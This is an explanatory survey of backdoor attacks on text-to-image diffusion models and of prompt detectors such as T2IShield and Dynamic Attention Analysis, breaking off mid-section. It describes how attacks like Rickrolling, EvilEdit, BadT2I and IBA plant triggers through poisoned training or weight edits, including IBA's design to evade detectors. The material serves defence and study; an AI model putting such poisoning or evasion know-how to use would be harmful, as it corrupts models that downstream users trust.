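# Detecting prompts that carry backdoor triggers in text-to-image models

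## How triggers get into text-to-image models and what a prompt detector must do

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. A backdoor is a hidden change to the model that makes it produce content an attacker chose whenever the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger may be a character, a word, a phrase or a sentence structure. On all other prompts, the backdoored model works normally. A prompt detector scores each incoming prompt while the model is in use and labels it triggered or benign, so that the operator can block triggered prompts before anyone receives the image.

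Most people who need a prompt detector did not train the model they run. Training one from scratch takes a vast number of images and a lot of computing power, so individuals and small companies download a finished model from a public hub such as Hugging Face or Civitai. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) describes the risk that an attacker can download a popular model, tamper with it and share the altered version, perhaps under an address that looks like the original's.

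An obvious precaution is to test the model before using it. *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) assumes a user who measures image quality on ordinary data and keeps the model if the quality is good enough. A common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones; lower is better. This test can miss a backdoor completely. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) reports an FID of 12.97 for a clean copy of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, and between 12.75 and 13.44 for eight backdoored copies, two of which scored better than the clean one. Some attacks do raise the FID noticeably. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks, one of which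 raised the FID from 19.08 to 72.05, while the other four gave values between 18.34 and 20.82. Further training on the user's own pictures does not reliably remove a backdoor either. One of the backdoors that Zhai and colleagues planted still worked after 10,000 additional training steps.

Someone, not necessarily the attacker, also has to put the trigger into a prompt. Struppek and colleagues pointed to tools that "improve" prompts by suggesting or substituting words, which could insert a character that the user never notices. If the trigger is a phrase like "beautiful cat", users will type it on their own. Sometimes the attacker is the user, for instance someone who wants pornographic output from a service that filters prompts and so needs a prompt that looks innocent. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, described a less noticeable harm, in which a model draws speed-limit signs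 for prompts about stop signs and the pictures go unchecked into the training data of a traffic-sign recogniser.

Defences can act on the training process, the finished model or the model's input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* that protecting the training process is impractical for someone who only has the finished model. Methods that search a model for backdoors and repair it face an enormous number of possible triggers, and the repair can spoil normal images. Input-level defences, which include prompt detectors, screen the model's input without changing the model.

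### From prompt to image

Prompt detectors differ mainly in which stage of image generation they measure. An example prompt for Stable Diffusion, the model used in most of this research, is "a beautiful cat walking among people".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed dictionary. It adds one marker before the first word and another after the last, and pads the sequence to a standard length. Without padding, the example has eight tokens, six for words and two for markers. The tokenizer works on character codes rather than shapes, so a Cyrillic "o" gives a different result from a Latin "o" even though they look the same on a screen. Invisible characters also count as input.

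The text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion is a neural network called CLIP, then converts the eight tokens into eight lists of numbers, called embeddings. Each embedding reflects the token's context as well as the token itself, so the one for "cat" also partly reflects "beautiful". *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the closing marker, called the end-of-prompt token, works as a summary of the whole prompt, and the paper's detector relies on this token.

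The image starts as random noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of it to save computation. At each denoising step, a network called the U-Net estimates the noise in this compressed image, and the program removes part of that noise. After about 50 steps, a decoder expands the finished compressed image into pixels.

The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. In each of these layers, at every denoising step, the model computes

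$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The matrix $Q$ (the "queries") has one row for each position in the image, computed from the U-Net's current features at that position. The matrix $K$ (the "keys") has one row for each token, computed by multiplying the token's embedding by learned weights. The superscript $\mathsf T$ means that the rows and columns of $K$ are swapped, so $QK^{\mathsf T}$ has a row for every image position and a column for every token. Each cell holds a score for how well that position and token match. Dividing by the square root of $d$, the length of a row of $Q$ or $K$, keeps the scores from growing merely because the rows are long. Softmax then converts each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, if the only tokens were "cat", "people" and "walking", and their scores at one position were 3, 1 and 0, the weights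 would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The layer then multiplies $M$ by a third matrix, $V$ (the "values"), which also has one row per token and is computed from the embeddings with another set of learned weights. At the position in the example, the result is a weighted average of the rows of $V$, with 84% of the weight on the row for "cat", and it guides the denoising there.

Each column of $M$, arranged in the shape of the image, is the cross-attention map of one token. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each map is a 16 by 16 grid, and the model produces a new set at every step. In a clean model, the map for "cat" is strongest where the cat takes shape. $K$ and $V$, unlike $M$, depend only on the text, so a defender with the model's weights can compute them without generating an image.

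### Six attacks that recur in the tests

An attacker can tamper with almost any part of this machinery. Struppek and colleagues altered the text encoder so that a look-alike character in the prompt makes it produce the embeddings of a different prompt. Chou and colleagues left the text encoder untouched and put a working backdoor in a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra weights that users load on top of a model. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, misused Textual Inversion, a popular way to teach a model a new object from a few pictures by adding an entry to its dictionary. Zhai and colleagues' BadT2I attack poisons the training of the U-Net. Wang and colleagues' EvilEdit attack needs no training, because it directly edits the weights that produce $K$ and $V$, which takes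 about a second on a consumer graphics card. Zhang and colleagues designed their Invisible Backdoor Attack (IBA) specifically to evade detectors.

| Attack | Trigger | Altered component | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "o" | Text encoder | The attacker's prompt replaces the user's; in a second version only a style or attribute changes |
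| VillanDiffusion | Word | LoRA weights | A fixed target image appears |
| Personalization (Textual Inversion) | Phrase, such as "beautiful car" | Text encoder's dictionary and embeddings | One particular object, such as a certain dog, replaces the object in the prompt |
| BadT2I | Invisible (zero-width) character | U-Net, through poisoned training | A patch appears in a corner, one object becomes another, or the style changes |
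| EvilEdit | Phrase, such as "beautiful cat" | Cross-attention weights, 2.2% of all parameters | One object becomes another |
| IBA | Sentence structure | Text encoder | The attacker's prompt replaces the user's |

The trigger column lists typical triggers. Researchers have also run BadT2I with the sentence "I like this photo." and VillanDiffusion with two trigger tokens instead of one.

Some attacks are more reliable than others. Zhang and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that yield the attacker's target, at 99.5% for VillanDiffusion, 97.5% for IBA and 97.25% for Rickrolling, but 75.75% for EvilEdit and 65.5% for BadT2I. One reason may be that changing one element of a scene while preserving the rest is harder than pasting something on top. For BadT2I, Zhai and colleagues reached 98.8% with a pasted patch, and at best 73% with a swapped object and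 75.7% with a changed style. However, Wang and colleagues reported success rates of up to 100% for EvilEdit in their own tests.

In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published the first prompt detector for text-to-image models. The same four researchers then built IBA, an attack that evades it, and wrote *Dynamic Attention Analysis*, which tests a new detector against IBA. Most of the evidence on prompt detectors comes from these six attacks, but attackers have other options. For example, *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) ties the backdoor to a prompt's meaning instead of its wording.

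### Universal and class-specific backdoors

How much of the image a trigger controls matters more to a detector than what the trigger looks like. Xu, Zhong and colleagues divided attacks on this basis in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*. In a universal backdoor, the trigger makes the image match the attacker's target whatever else is in the prompt. In an example from Struppek and colleagues, a prompt for boats on a lake returns a picture of the singer Rick Astley. In a class-specific backdoor, the trigger changes one thing in the image and the prompt still determines the rest. When Xu and colleagues gave an EvilEdit model a prompt about a beautiful cat walking among people, the image showed a zebra instead of the cat, but still included the people.

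Zhai and colleagues plotted the trigger's cross-attention map in three BadT2I models and found that it differed by type of backdoor. With a patch backdoor, attention fell on the corner where the patch appears. With a backdoor that turns dogs into cats, it fell on the nose, whiskers and ears, the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. With a style backdoor, it spread over the whole image. The dog-to-cat backdoor also worked on a word related to "dog". A triggered prompt about a puppy produced a kitten, though the word "puppy" had not appeared in the poisoned training.

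The first prompt detectors assumed that backdoors were universal. In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) traced this to an assumption they call trigger dominance, which is that the trigger fixes the output whatever else the input contains. The assumption comes from work on classifiers, where it is reasonable. A classifier gives a single label, so if a trigger forces that label, a defender can detect it by varying the rest of the input and checking whether the label stays the same. But when a backdoor changes only one part of a picture, varying the rest of the prompt still changes the rest of the picture, much as it does for a benign prompt.

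Zhai and colleagues checked the dominance assumption inside four backdoored models. Using 500 samples, they masked single tokens and measured the change in neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons whose output exceeds a set level. Masking an ordinary word of a triggered prompt changed coverage very little in the Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion models, as the assumption predicts, but did change it in the BadT2I and EvilEdit models.

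This explains the pattern in the detection results. T2IShield tests for assimilation, in which a trigger makes the attention maps of all other tokens resemble its own. UFID, a detector by Guan and colleagues, alters the prompt several times and flags it if the resulting images are unusually similar. Both methods rely on the trigger overriding the other words. Xu and colleagues found assimilation in Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion but not in EvilEdit or Personalization. In the latter two attacks, the maps looked like those of a clean prompt, except that the trigger's map followed the attacker's object.

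Rickrolling has one version that replaces the whole prompt and another that changes only a style, so an attack's name does not always identify the kind of backdoor it plants. A detector that relies on dominance can also miss a backdoor whose effect is universal. IBA, for example, replaces the user's prompt entirely, but its trigger is the arrangement of the words, so adding, deleting or swapping words tends to destroy it. The images then vary as much as they would for a benign prompt.

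A detector for class-specific backdoors must therefore start from a weaker assumption. Xu and colleagues assumed only that a trigger distorts the meaning of some object word in the prompt. This covers more attacks, but ordinary words can also change the meaning of an object word. "Toy" changes what "car" should look like even in a clean model. Because some benign words strongly affect their neighbours, Xu and colleagues had to add a correction to keep false alarms down.

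### What the defender has to work with

Detectors already existed for unconditional diffusion models, which generate images from noise alone. Attackers activate a backdoor in these models by putting the trigger in the starting noise. DisDet, a detector by Sui and colleagues, measures how far the distribution of the starting noise departs from the expected Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and flags the input if the gap exceeds a threshold. According to Wang and colleagues, it detects nearly 100% of triggered inputs with little computation. DisDet can't detect the attacks on text-to-image models, because they put the trigger in the prompt and leave the starting noise unchanged.

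Papers on prompt detectors state their remaining assumptions in a threat model, which describes what the attacker and defender each control and know. In these papers, the attacker controls the model's weights until its release but does not know which prompts people will later write. The defender does not know whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger is, or what it produces.

Defenders differ in how much of the model they can inspect. Someone who has downloaded a model has white-box access, meaning they have its weights and can record attention maps, embeddings and neuron outputs during generation. T2IShield and most of its successors require this. A customer of an online image service has black-box access, with only prompts and finished images to work from. UFID works with black-box access, but it has to generate several images for every prompt it checks. Efficiency matters even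 to defenders with white-box access. Zhai and colleagues set two goals for a detector, accuracy and efficiency. They wanted efficiency because the likely victims have little computing power and because a detector running on live traffic has to keep up with it.

The defender also needs a threshold, the score above which (or, for some detectors, below which) a prompt counts as suspicious. Papers disagree about which prompts a defender can fairly use to set it. For one version of T2IShield, Wang and colleagues studied the scores of 3,000 benign prompts and 3,000 triggered prompts from two known attacks. Zhai and colleagues objected that a real defender does not know the type of backdoor in advance, and set their threshold from benign prompts alone. Their approach is closer to the situation of someone who has downloaded an unfamiliar model, because benign prompts are easy to collect, while collecting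 triggered ones requires that somebody has already found the trigger.

### Measuring a detector

Once a threshold is set, each test prompt falls into one of four groups. The counts below are invented and assume a test with 500 triggered and 500 benign prompts.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts | 400 | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 25 | 475 |

Recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags: 400 of 500, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really contain a trigger: 400 of 425, or 94.1%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

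$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 86.5% here. The harmonic mean lies close to the smaller of the two numbers when they are far apart, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging almost nothing. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the detector wrongly flags: 25 of 500, or 5%. Some papers also report accuracy, the share of all prompts that end up on the right side, which is 87.5% in this case. Precision, F1 and accuracy all depend on the even split between triggered and benign prompts, which live traffic is unlikely to match.

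All of these figures are measured at a single threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, abbreviated AUC or AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The two kinds of measure can differ greatly. When Wang and colleagues ran the simpler version of T2IShield on IBA prompts, its AUC was 0.94 but its F1 was below 0.01. The detector scored most triggered prompts as more suspicious than the benign ones, but the fixed threshold was in the wrong place, so it caught almost none of them. The F1 better reflects how the detector would have performed for a defender who had to choose the threshold in advance.

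Detection also depends on how much of the prompt a backdoor overrides. Zhai and colleagues ran the same version of T2IShield on both forms of Rickrolling. Its AUC was 0.954 on the form that replaces the whole prompt and 0.503, about chance, on the form that changes an attribute or style.

The make-up of the test set also affects the results. Wang and colleagues created their benign prompts by deleting the trigger from triggered ones, so that a detector could not succeed by picking up unrelated differences in topic or phrasing. They also used two vision-language models to discard triggered prompts that failed to produce the attacker's target. Zhai and colleagues did similar filtering for EvilEdit and Personalization, the two attacks that worked less well on their captions. This filtering is reasonable because a trigger that fails does no harm, but it means that the recall reported in these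 papers covers only successful attacks.

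## Detecting triggers by the similarity of attention maps

T2IShield, published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, detects triggered prompts by looking for assimilation, the tendency of all the attention maps to resemble the trigger's. It offers two alternative tests for flagging a prompt and a slower search for finding the trigger in a flagged prompt. Both tests use maps that the model already computes, so a defender needs to generate only one image per prompt.

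### What assimilation looks like

In *T2IShield*, Wang and colleagues illustrate assimilation with the prompt "blonde man with glasses near beach". They averaged each word's cross-attention maps over the 50 denoising steps. Without a trigger, the averaged maps differ from word to word because each is strongest where the thing its word describes takes shape.

They then put a trigger into the same prompt. In a Rickrolling model, where the trigger was a Cyrillic letter that resembles a V, the maps of the other words took on both the shape and the strength of the trigger's map. In a VillanDiffusion model, where the trigger was the word "latte", the maps again shared a shape, but their strength still varied from word to word, so they looked somewhat more like those of a benign prompt.

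The authors' explanation is that a trigger can only produce the attacker's content if it suppresses the other tokens. They offer this as an intuition, without an experiment that isolates the cause, but the way Rickrolling works supports it. Struppek and colleagues trained an altered text encoder $\tilde E$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} d\big(E(y_t),\ \tilde E(v \oplus t)\big)$$

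Here $v$ is an ordinary prompt from a training set $X$, $v \oplus t$ is the same prompt with the trigger in it, $y_t$ is the attacker's prompt, $E$ is the original encoder, and $d$ measures how different two embeddings are. In the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt, $y_t$ is the same for every $v$, so the encoder learns to turn all triggered prompts into nearly the same embeddings. The U-Net computes its keys from those embeddings, so the key for "glasses" no longer carries much information about glasses, and its attention map need not follow them.

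VillanDiffusion does not change the text encoder, so "glasses" and "beach" keep separate embeddings, which may be why their attention maps still differ in strength. But the model generates a fixed target image, which need not contain glasses or a beach for those maps to highlight.

### Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation

The simpler test, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT), measures how far a prompt's maps spread around their average. The Frobenius norm of a grid of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a prompt with $L$ tokens, let $M^{(i)}$ be the map of token $i$ averaged over the 50 steps, and let $\bar M$ be the average of all $L$ maps. The score is

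$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\lVert M^{(i)} - \bar M\right\rVert_F$$

FTT flags the prompt if $F$ is below 2.5. A low score means the maps are close to their average and therefore to one another.

A small example with invented numbers uses three words and maps of only four cells:

$$M^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.1\\0.1&0.3\end{pmatrix},\quad M^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.7\\0.1&0.3\end{pmatrix},\quad M^{(3)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1\\0.7&0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

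Each word has its own part of the image, as in a benign prompt. The average map is 0.3 in every cell. The first map differs from it by 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 and 0, so its distance from the average is $\sqrt{0.16+0.04+0.04+0}\approx 0.49$. The other two maps are equally far from it, so $F \approx 0.49$.

Now suppose that a trigger pulls all three words towards the top-left cell:

$$M^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad M^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad M^{(3)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.1\\0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

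The average map equals the second one, so the distances are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and $F$ drops to about 0.07. These maps have the same shape but different strengths, like those of VillanDiffusion. If the strengths also matched, as they nearly do in Rickrolling, $F$ would be 0. Real scores are much larger because a 16 by 16 map has 256 cells to add up instead of four, so the threshold of 2.5 doesn't apply to the toy maps.

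The score also depends on the length of the prompt. Consider an idealised benign prompt whose tokens divide the image equally, with every position giving all its weight to one token. For 16 by 16 maps, the formula then gives

$$F = 16\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{L}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\right)}$$

which is 4.8 for 10 tokens but only 2.5 for 40. Real maps are less tidy, but the calculation suggests that a long benign prompt can get a low score simply because many tokens share the image. Wang and colleagues balanced the lengths of the prompts they used to study the scores. That keeps length from distorting the choice of threshold, but a single threshold still has to serve short and long prompts alike.

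The scores of triggered prompts form two humps. Rickrolling prompts form the one at lower scores, and VillanDiffusion prompts form the one at higher scores, which overlaps considerably with the benign scores. FTT has no classifier to train, but its threshold depends on these two known attacks. The value of 2.5 was chosen from several because it gave the best average F1 over the two.

### Covariance Discriminant Analysis

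FTT's single score measures how much the maps differ, but not how they differ. In the first toy set, the three words peak in three different cells, so the maps vary in two independent directions. In the second set, only the strength of one cell varies. If that strength varied enough, FTT could give an assimilated prompt the same score as a benign one, even though the assimilated prompt's maps all had the same shape.

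Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA) keeps information about how a prompt's attention maps differ from one another. It treats the maps as a set of images and classifies the whole set at once, an approach taken from image recognition.

CDA first writes each map as a list of numbers, 256 for a 16 by 16 map. Most are close to zero, so it shortens each list to 20 numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The authors found that 20 worked best. They reasoned that more would add irrelevant noise and fewer would lose useful features.

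CDA next subtracts the average of the $L$ shortened lists from each of them. With the remainder for token $i$ written as a column $r_i$, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L} r_i\, r_i^{\mathsf T}$$

This is a 20 by 20 table. Its diagonal entries measure how much each of the 20 numbers varies from token to token, and the other entries measure how much each pair of numbers rises and falls together. The table is the same size whether the prompt has eight tokens or 70, so prompts of different lengths are easy to compare. For the toy maps, without the PCA step, the variances along the two main directions are both 0.18 for the benign set, but 0.01 and 0 for the assimilated set.

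A simple linear classifier works poorly on covariance matrices as they stand, because the set of valid covariance matrices forms a curved space in which ordinary straight-line distances can mislead. CDA flattens this space with a matrix logarithm. It splits $C$ into its main directions $U$ and the variances $\Sigma$ along them, takes the logarithm of each variance, and puts the matrix back together:

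$$\log(C) = U\,\log(\Sigma)\,U^{\mathsf T}$$

The logarithm turns variances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 into about −2.3, −4.6 and −6.9. Equal ratios become equal differences, so a direction with little variation can still influence the result. The logarithm exists only if every variance is above zero, and $L$ maps can vary in at most $L-1$ directions. A program therefore needs a workaround for prompts with fewer than 21 tokens, such as adding a small constant to the diagonal of $C$.

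The last step is linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier. From correctly labeled examples of triggered and benign prompts, it learns a weighted sum of the matrix entries that puts the two groups as far apart as possible while keeping each group tightly clustered. The distribution of these sums for triggered prompts had one peak instead of two and overlapped less with the distribution for benign prompts than under FTT.

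### Results on the two attacks

Wang and colleagues built their backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4, with eight triggers for Rickrolling and eight for VillanDiffusion. They used 3,000 triggered and 3,000 benign prompts for training, and as many of each for testing. The benign training prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users, and the triggered ones were benign prompts with a trigger added or substituted. The training and test sets had different triggers and target images, so a detector could not do well just by memorising the maps of particular triggers.

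| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

CDA has an average F1 of 88.9% across the two attacks, compared with 86.5% for FTT. However, FTT is the better choice against Rickrolling, while CDA is better against VillanDiffusion.

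The paper attributes the lower scores on VillanDiffusion to the varying strength of its maps, which makes its triggered prompts resemble benign ones. This explanation is incomplete, because FTT's recall is nearly the same for VillanDiffusion as for Rickrolling, while its precision is much lower. About one in three prompts that FTT flagged in the VillanDiffusion test was benign, against fewer than one in 13 in the Rickrolling test. The threshold was the same in both tests, so benign prompts probably scored lower in the VillanDiffusion test, perhaps because the added LoRA weights changed their maps too.

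Results also varied between triggers. CDA detected 93% of the prompts with one Rickrolling trigger character but only 78% of those with another. FTT detected every prompt containing the VillanDiffusion trigger "mignneko", but only 61% of the prompts it flagged in that test contained the trigger.

The triggers in these tests were new, but they came from the same attacks used to set up the detectors. Wang and colleagues also set up each detector on one attack and tested it on the other, which is closer to defending against an unfamiliar backdoor.

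| Test | Attack used for set-up | F1 on Rickrolling | F1 on VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 94.7% | 76.9% |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 93.0% | 79.0% |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 79.7% | 81.5% |

CDA depends more on its training data. After training on VillanDiffusion alone, it detected Rickrolling triggers with 98.9% precision but only 67.6% recall. Its F1 on Rickrolling was 79.7%, compared with 90.8% after training on both attacks. Training on both also raised its F1 on VillanDiffusion from 81.5% to 86.9%.

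Choosing FTT's threshold on Rickrolling alone barely changed its F1 on VillanDiffusion, but it did change the kind of error FTT made. FTT caught 71.0% of VillanDiffusion prompts with this threshold, compared with 95.8% at the shared threshold, while its precision rose from 66.1% to 86.4%. An operator would notice the difference, because the stricter threshold lets through more than a quarter of the attacks.

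Even this is a fairly easy form of transfer, because both attacks are universal backdoors that produce assimilation, which is the signal the tests measure.

### Finding the trigger by halving the prompt

After FTT or CDA flags a prompt, T2IShield searches for the trigger by repeatedly cutting the prompt in half. The half that contains the trigger should still produce the attacker's image.

Suppose that the flagged prompt is "blonde man with red glasses near beach latte", that "latte" is the trigger, and that the model has drawn the attacker's picture of a cat. For simplicity, each word counts as one token. The search goes as follows:

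1. It generates an image from the first half, "blonde man with red". This shows a man and doesn't resemble the cat picture.
2. It generates an image from the second half, "glasses near beach latte". This shows the cat again, so the search continues with these four words.
3. It splits them into "glasses near" and "beach latte", and only the second pair gives the cat.
4. It tries "beach" and then "latte". The single word "latte" gives the cat, so the search returns it as the trigger.

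The program uses CLIP to decide whether two images match. Besides the text encoder used in Stable Diffusion, CLIP has an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. Two images match if their similarity is above 0.85. If neither half of the prompt produces an image that matches the original, the program stops searching and treats the prompt as a false alarm. The search can therefore clear some of the benign prompts that FTT or CDA flagged, but it can't recover triggered prompts that they missed.

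Wang and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 benign prompts, using five similarity thresholds. The best setting reached an F1 of 86.4%. CLIP outperformed DINOv2, another network for comparing images, at every threshold. They think this is because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to encode prompts. After locating a trigger, they could also edit the model's weights to stop it from working.

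The search also separates triggered from benign prompts, so it could in principle serve as a detector on its own. The paper rejects this as too slow. The example above needs six extra images, and in the paper's measurements the search took nearly three times as long as generating the original image. Running the search only on flagged prompts keeps the total time down if the detector flags few prompts.

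The method relies on a stronger version of trigger dominance than FTT and CDA do. The trigger must fit into one half of the prompt at every cut, and it must give nearly the same picture however many of the other words are gone. Xu and colleagues repeated the search on four attacks and found that the result depended heavily on whether these conditions held:

| Attack | Kind of backdoor | F1 for locating the trigger |
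|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Universal | 91.05% |
| Rickrolling | Universal | 79.09% |
| Personalization | Class-specific | 9.40% |
| EvilEdit | Class-specific | 0.00% |

The average for the two universal backdoors is 85.1%, close to the original result. The prompt "a beautiful cat walking among people" shows why detection fails on EvilEdit. The trigger is "beautiful cat" and the target is a zebra, so the full prompt gives a zebra among people. Half of the prompt, if it contains the whole trigger, gives a zebra without the people, which may already fall below the similarity threshold. Even if it passes, the search keeps cutting until one token is left, and neither "beautiful" nor "cat" activates the backdoor alone.

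### Attacks that leave the maps distinct

T2IShield tested its method only on Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, and other researchers soon found attacks without assimilation. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) plotted attention maps for both attacks and for Textual Inversion, the personalization method that Huang and colleagues turned into an attack. They had tied the triggers "beautiful car" and "[V]" to four pictures of a Chow Chow dog. Assimilation appeared in Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion but not in Textual Inversion, where each word's attention still fell on the right region. They concluded that T2IShield was unsuitable for this attack.

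This agrees with Xu and colleagues' comparison, which found no assimilation in EvilEdit or Personalization. It also agrees with *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, in which Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) saw assimilation clearly in VillanDiffusion but could still tell the maps of different tokens apart in EvilEdit.

All three groups judged this by looking at the maps of example prompts, which is weaker evidence than a measurement over a whole test set. But the detection scores support the same conclusion. *Dynamic Attention Analysis*, a later paper by Wang and colleagues, who also wrote *T2IShield*, tested FTT on EvilEdit and reported an F1 of 7.75%.

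Class-specific backdoors need not produce assimilation because they don't have to suppress the rest of the prompt. EvilEdit changes the weights that compute $K$ and $V$ so that "beautiful cat" gives roughly the keys and values of "zebra". The word "people" keeps its usual key. The queries at the positions where people appear still match that key best, so the map for "people" stays where it would be in a clean model. FTT measures only how much the maps differ from one another, and the trigger's map still differs from the others even though it follows a zebra instead of a cat.

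BadT2I's training objective preserves the effect of the other words in the prompt. To make the trigger turn dogs into cats, Zhai and colleagues started with real captions about cats, such as one about a cat sitting in an upturned umbrella. They changed "cat" to "dog", added the trigger, and trained the U-Net to predict the same noise that a frozen clean copy predicted for the original caption. The clean copy's predictions lead to an umbrella as well as a cat, so the backdoored model has to keep responding to "umbrella" to match them.

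The same reasoning applies to Rickrolling's second version, which changes only an attribute or a style. It uses the loss function given above, but $y_t$ is now the user's own prompt with one word replaced by the attacker's attribute, instead of a fixed prompt. The encoder therefore learns to preserve the meaning of everything else, which fits FTT's near-chance result on this version. Whether the same attack code produces assimilation depends only on the target the attacker chooses.

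Lin and colleagues measured how much of the prompted scene remains in the image under different attacks. GPT-4o wrote yes-or-no questions about everything in the prompt except the attacker's target, then answered them from the generated image. The share of "yes" answers was 5.5% for the version of Rickrolling that replaces the prompt, 82.2% for BadT2I's object swap, and 85.3% for EvilEdit. On similar questions about benign prompts, the three models scored 83% to 84%. By this measure, an EvilEdit trigger does not noticeably damage the rest of the image.

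Textual Inversion fits this account less well. Only 30.3% of the remaining content survived in Lin and colleagues' test, yet neither Chew and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues saw assimilation. The groups used different triggers and targets, which may explain part of the discrepancy. A trigger may also keep other objects out of the image without making their attention maps resemble its own. If so, a detector that relies on assimilation will miss some backdoors that override much of the prompt.

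An attacker can also weaken the signal on purpose. To build IBA, Zhang and colleagues studied the traces that earlier attacks leave, then added a term to the training objective to help the backdoor get past detectors.

The attention maps of a class-specific backdoor may still contain a clue that FTT and CDA do not use. Lin and colleagues noted that in EvilEdit the map for "dog" lies over a cat. To use this clue, a detector would have to check what the model drew in each word's region, which requires the image as well as the maps.

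## Detecting triggers by how generation changes from step to step

FTT and CDA average each token's attention map over all 50 denoising steps before comparing the maps, which discards the order of changes. For example, attention that moves from left to right has the same average as attention that moves from right to left. Two later detectors measure the changes between steps instead. Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), which Wang and colleagues developed after T2IShield, tracks attention to the end-of-prompt token. TNC-Detect, from February 2026, tracks the model's predicted noise. Both can flag a prompt before the model has finished the image.

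### Slow attention at the end of the prompt

A token's key stays the same throughout generation, so its attention map changes from one step to the next only because the U-Net's features change as the picture takes shape. DAA compares how fast the maps of different tokens change.

Let $M_i^t$ be the map of token $i$ at step $t$, and let token $L$, the last one, be the end-of-prompt token. Wang and colleagues first looked at its change relative to the average change of the other tokens:

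$$R^t = \left(M_L^{t+1} - M_L^{t}\right) - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\left(M_i^{t+1} - M_i^{t}\right)$$

They computed this for 1,500 triggered and 1,500 benign prompts in the Rickrolling attack, averaged each group, and used PCA to reduce the result at each step to a point on a plane, so that each group's points formed a path. The points were closer together on the triggered path than on the benign one, which they took to mean slower change.

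They suggest that with a benign prompt, the model first attends to the token, which summarizes the prompt, and then shifts its attention to the important words. In their explanation, a trigger forces the model to follow a learned pattern, so attention spreads to the other words more slowly.

Such a shift would make the end-of-prompt token stand out because the attention weights at each image position add up to 1, so any weight one token loses must go to others. If the end-of-prompt token loses 0.30 at some position and six other tokens gain 0.05 each, its map changes six times as much there as each of the other maps. When a trigger delays the shift, this difference shrinks or disappears.

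There is reasonable evidence for the slow change, because the scores described below show it in other attacks too. There is much less evidence for the explanation, since no experiment traced where the attention went or tested whether a trigger's control over the image causes the delay.

The effect in Rickrolling could also have a more mundane explanation. A triggered prompt's embeddings may match those of the attacker's prompt position by position. If the two prompts differ in length, the position where the user's prompt ends would then no longer hold a normal summary, and that alone could make its attention map behave oddly. This can't fully explain the effect, since VillanDiffusion leaves the text encoder untouched and DAA still detects it almost perfectly. But it makes Rickrolling a poor choice of attack for the only plot of the effect.

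### DAA-I

The simpler of the two DAA scores, DAA-I, treats each map as independent of the others (hence the "I"). It replaces each change with its Frobenius norm, the same measure of size that FTT uses, and adds up the differences over a short run of early steps $S$:

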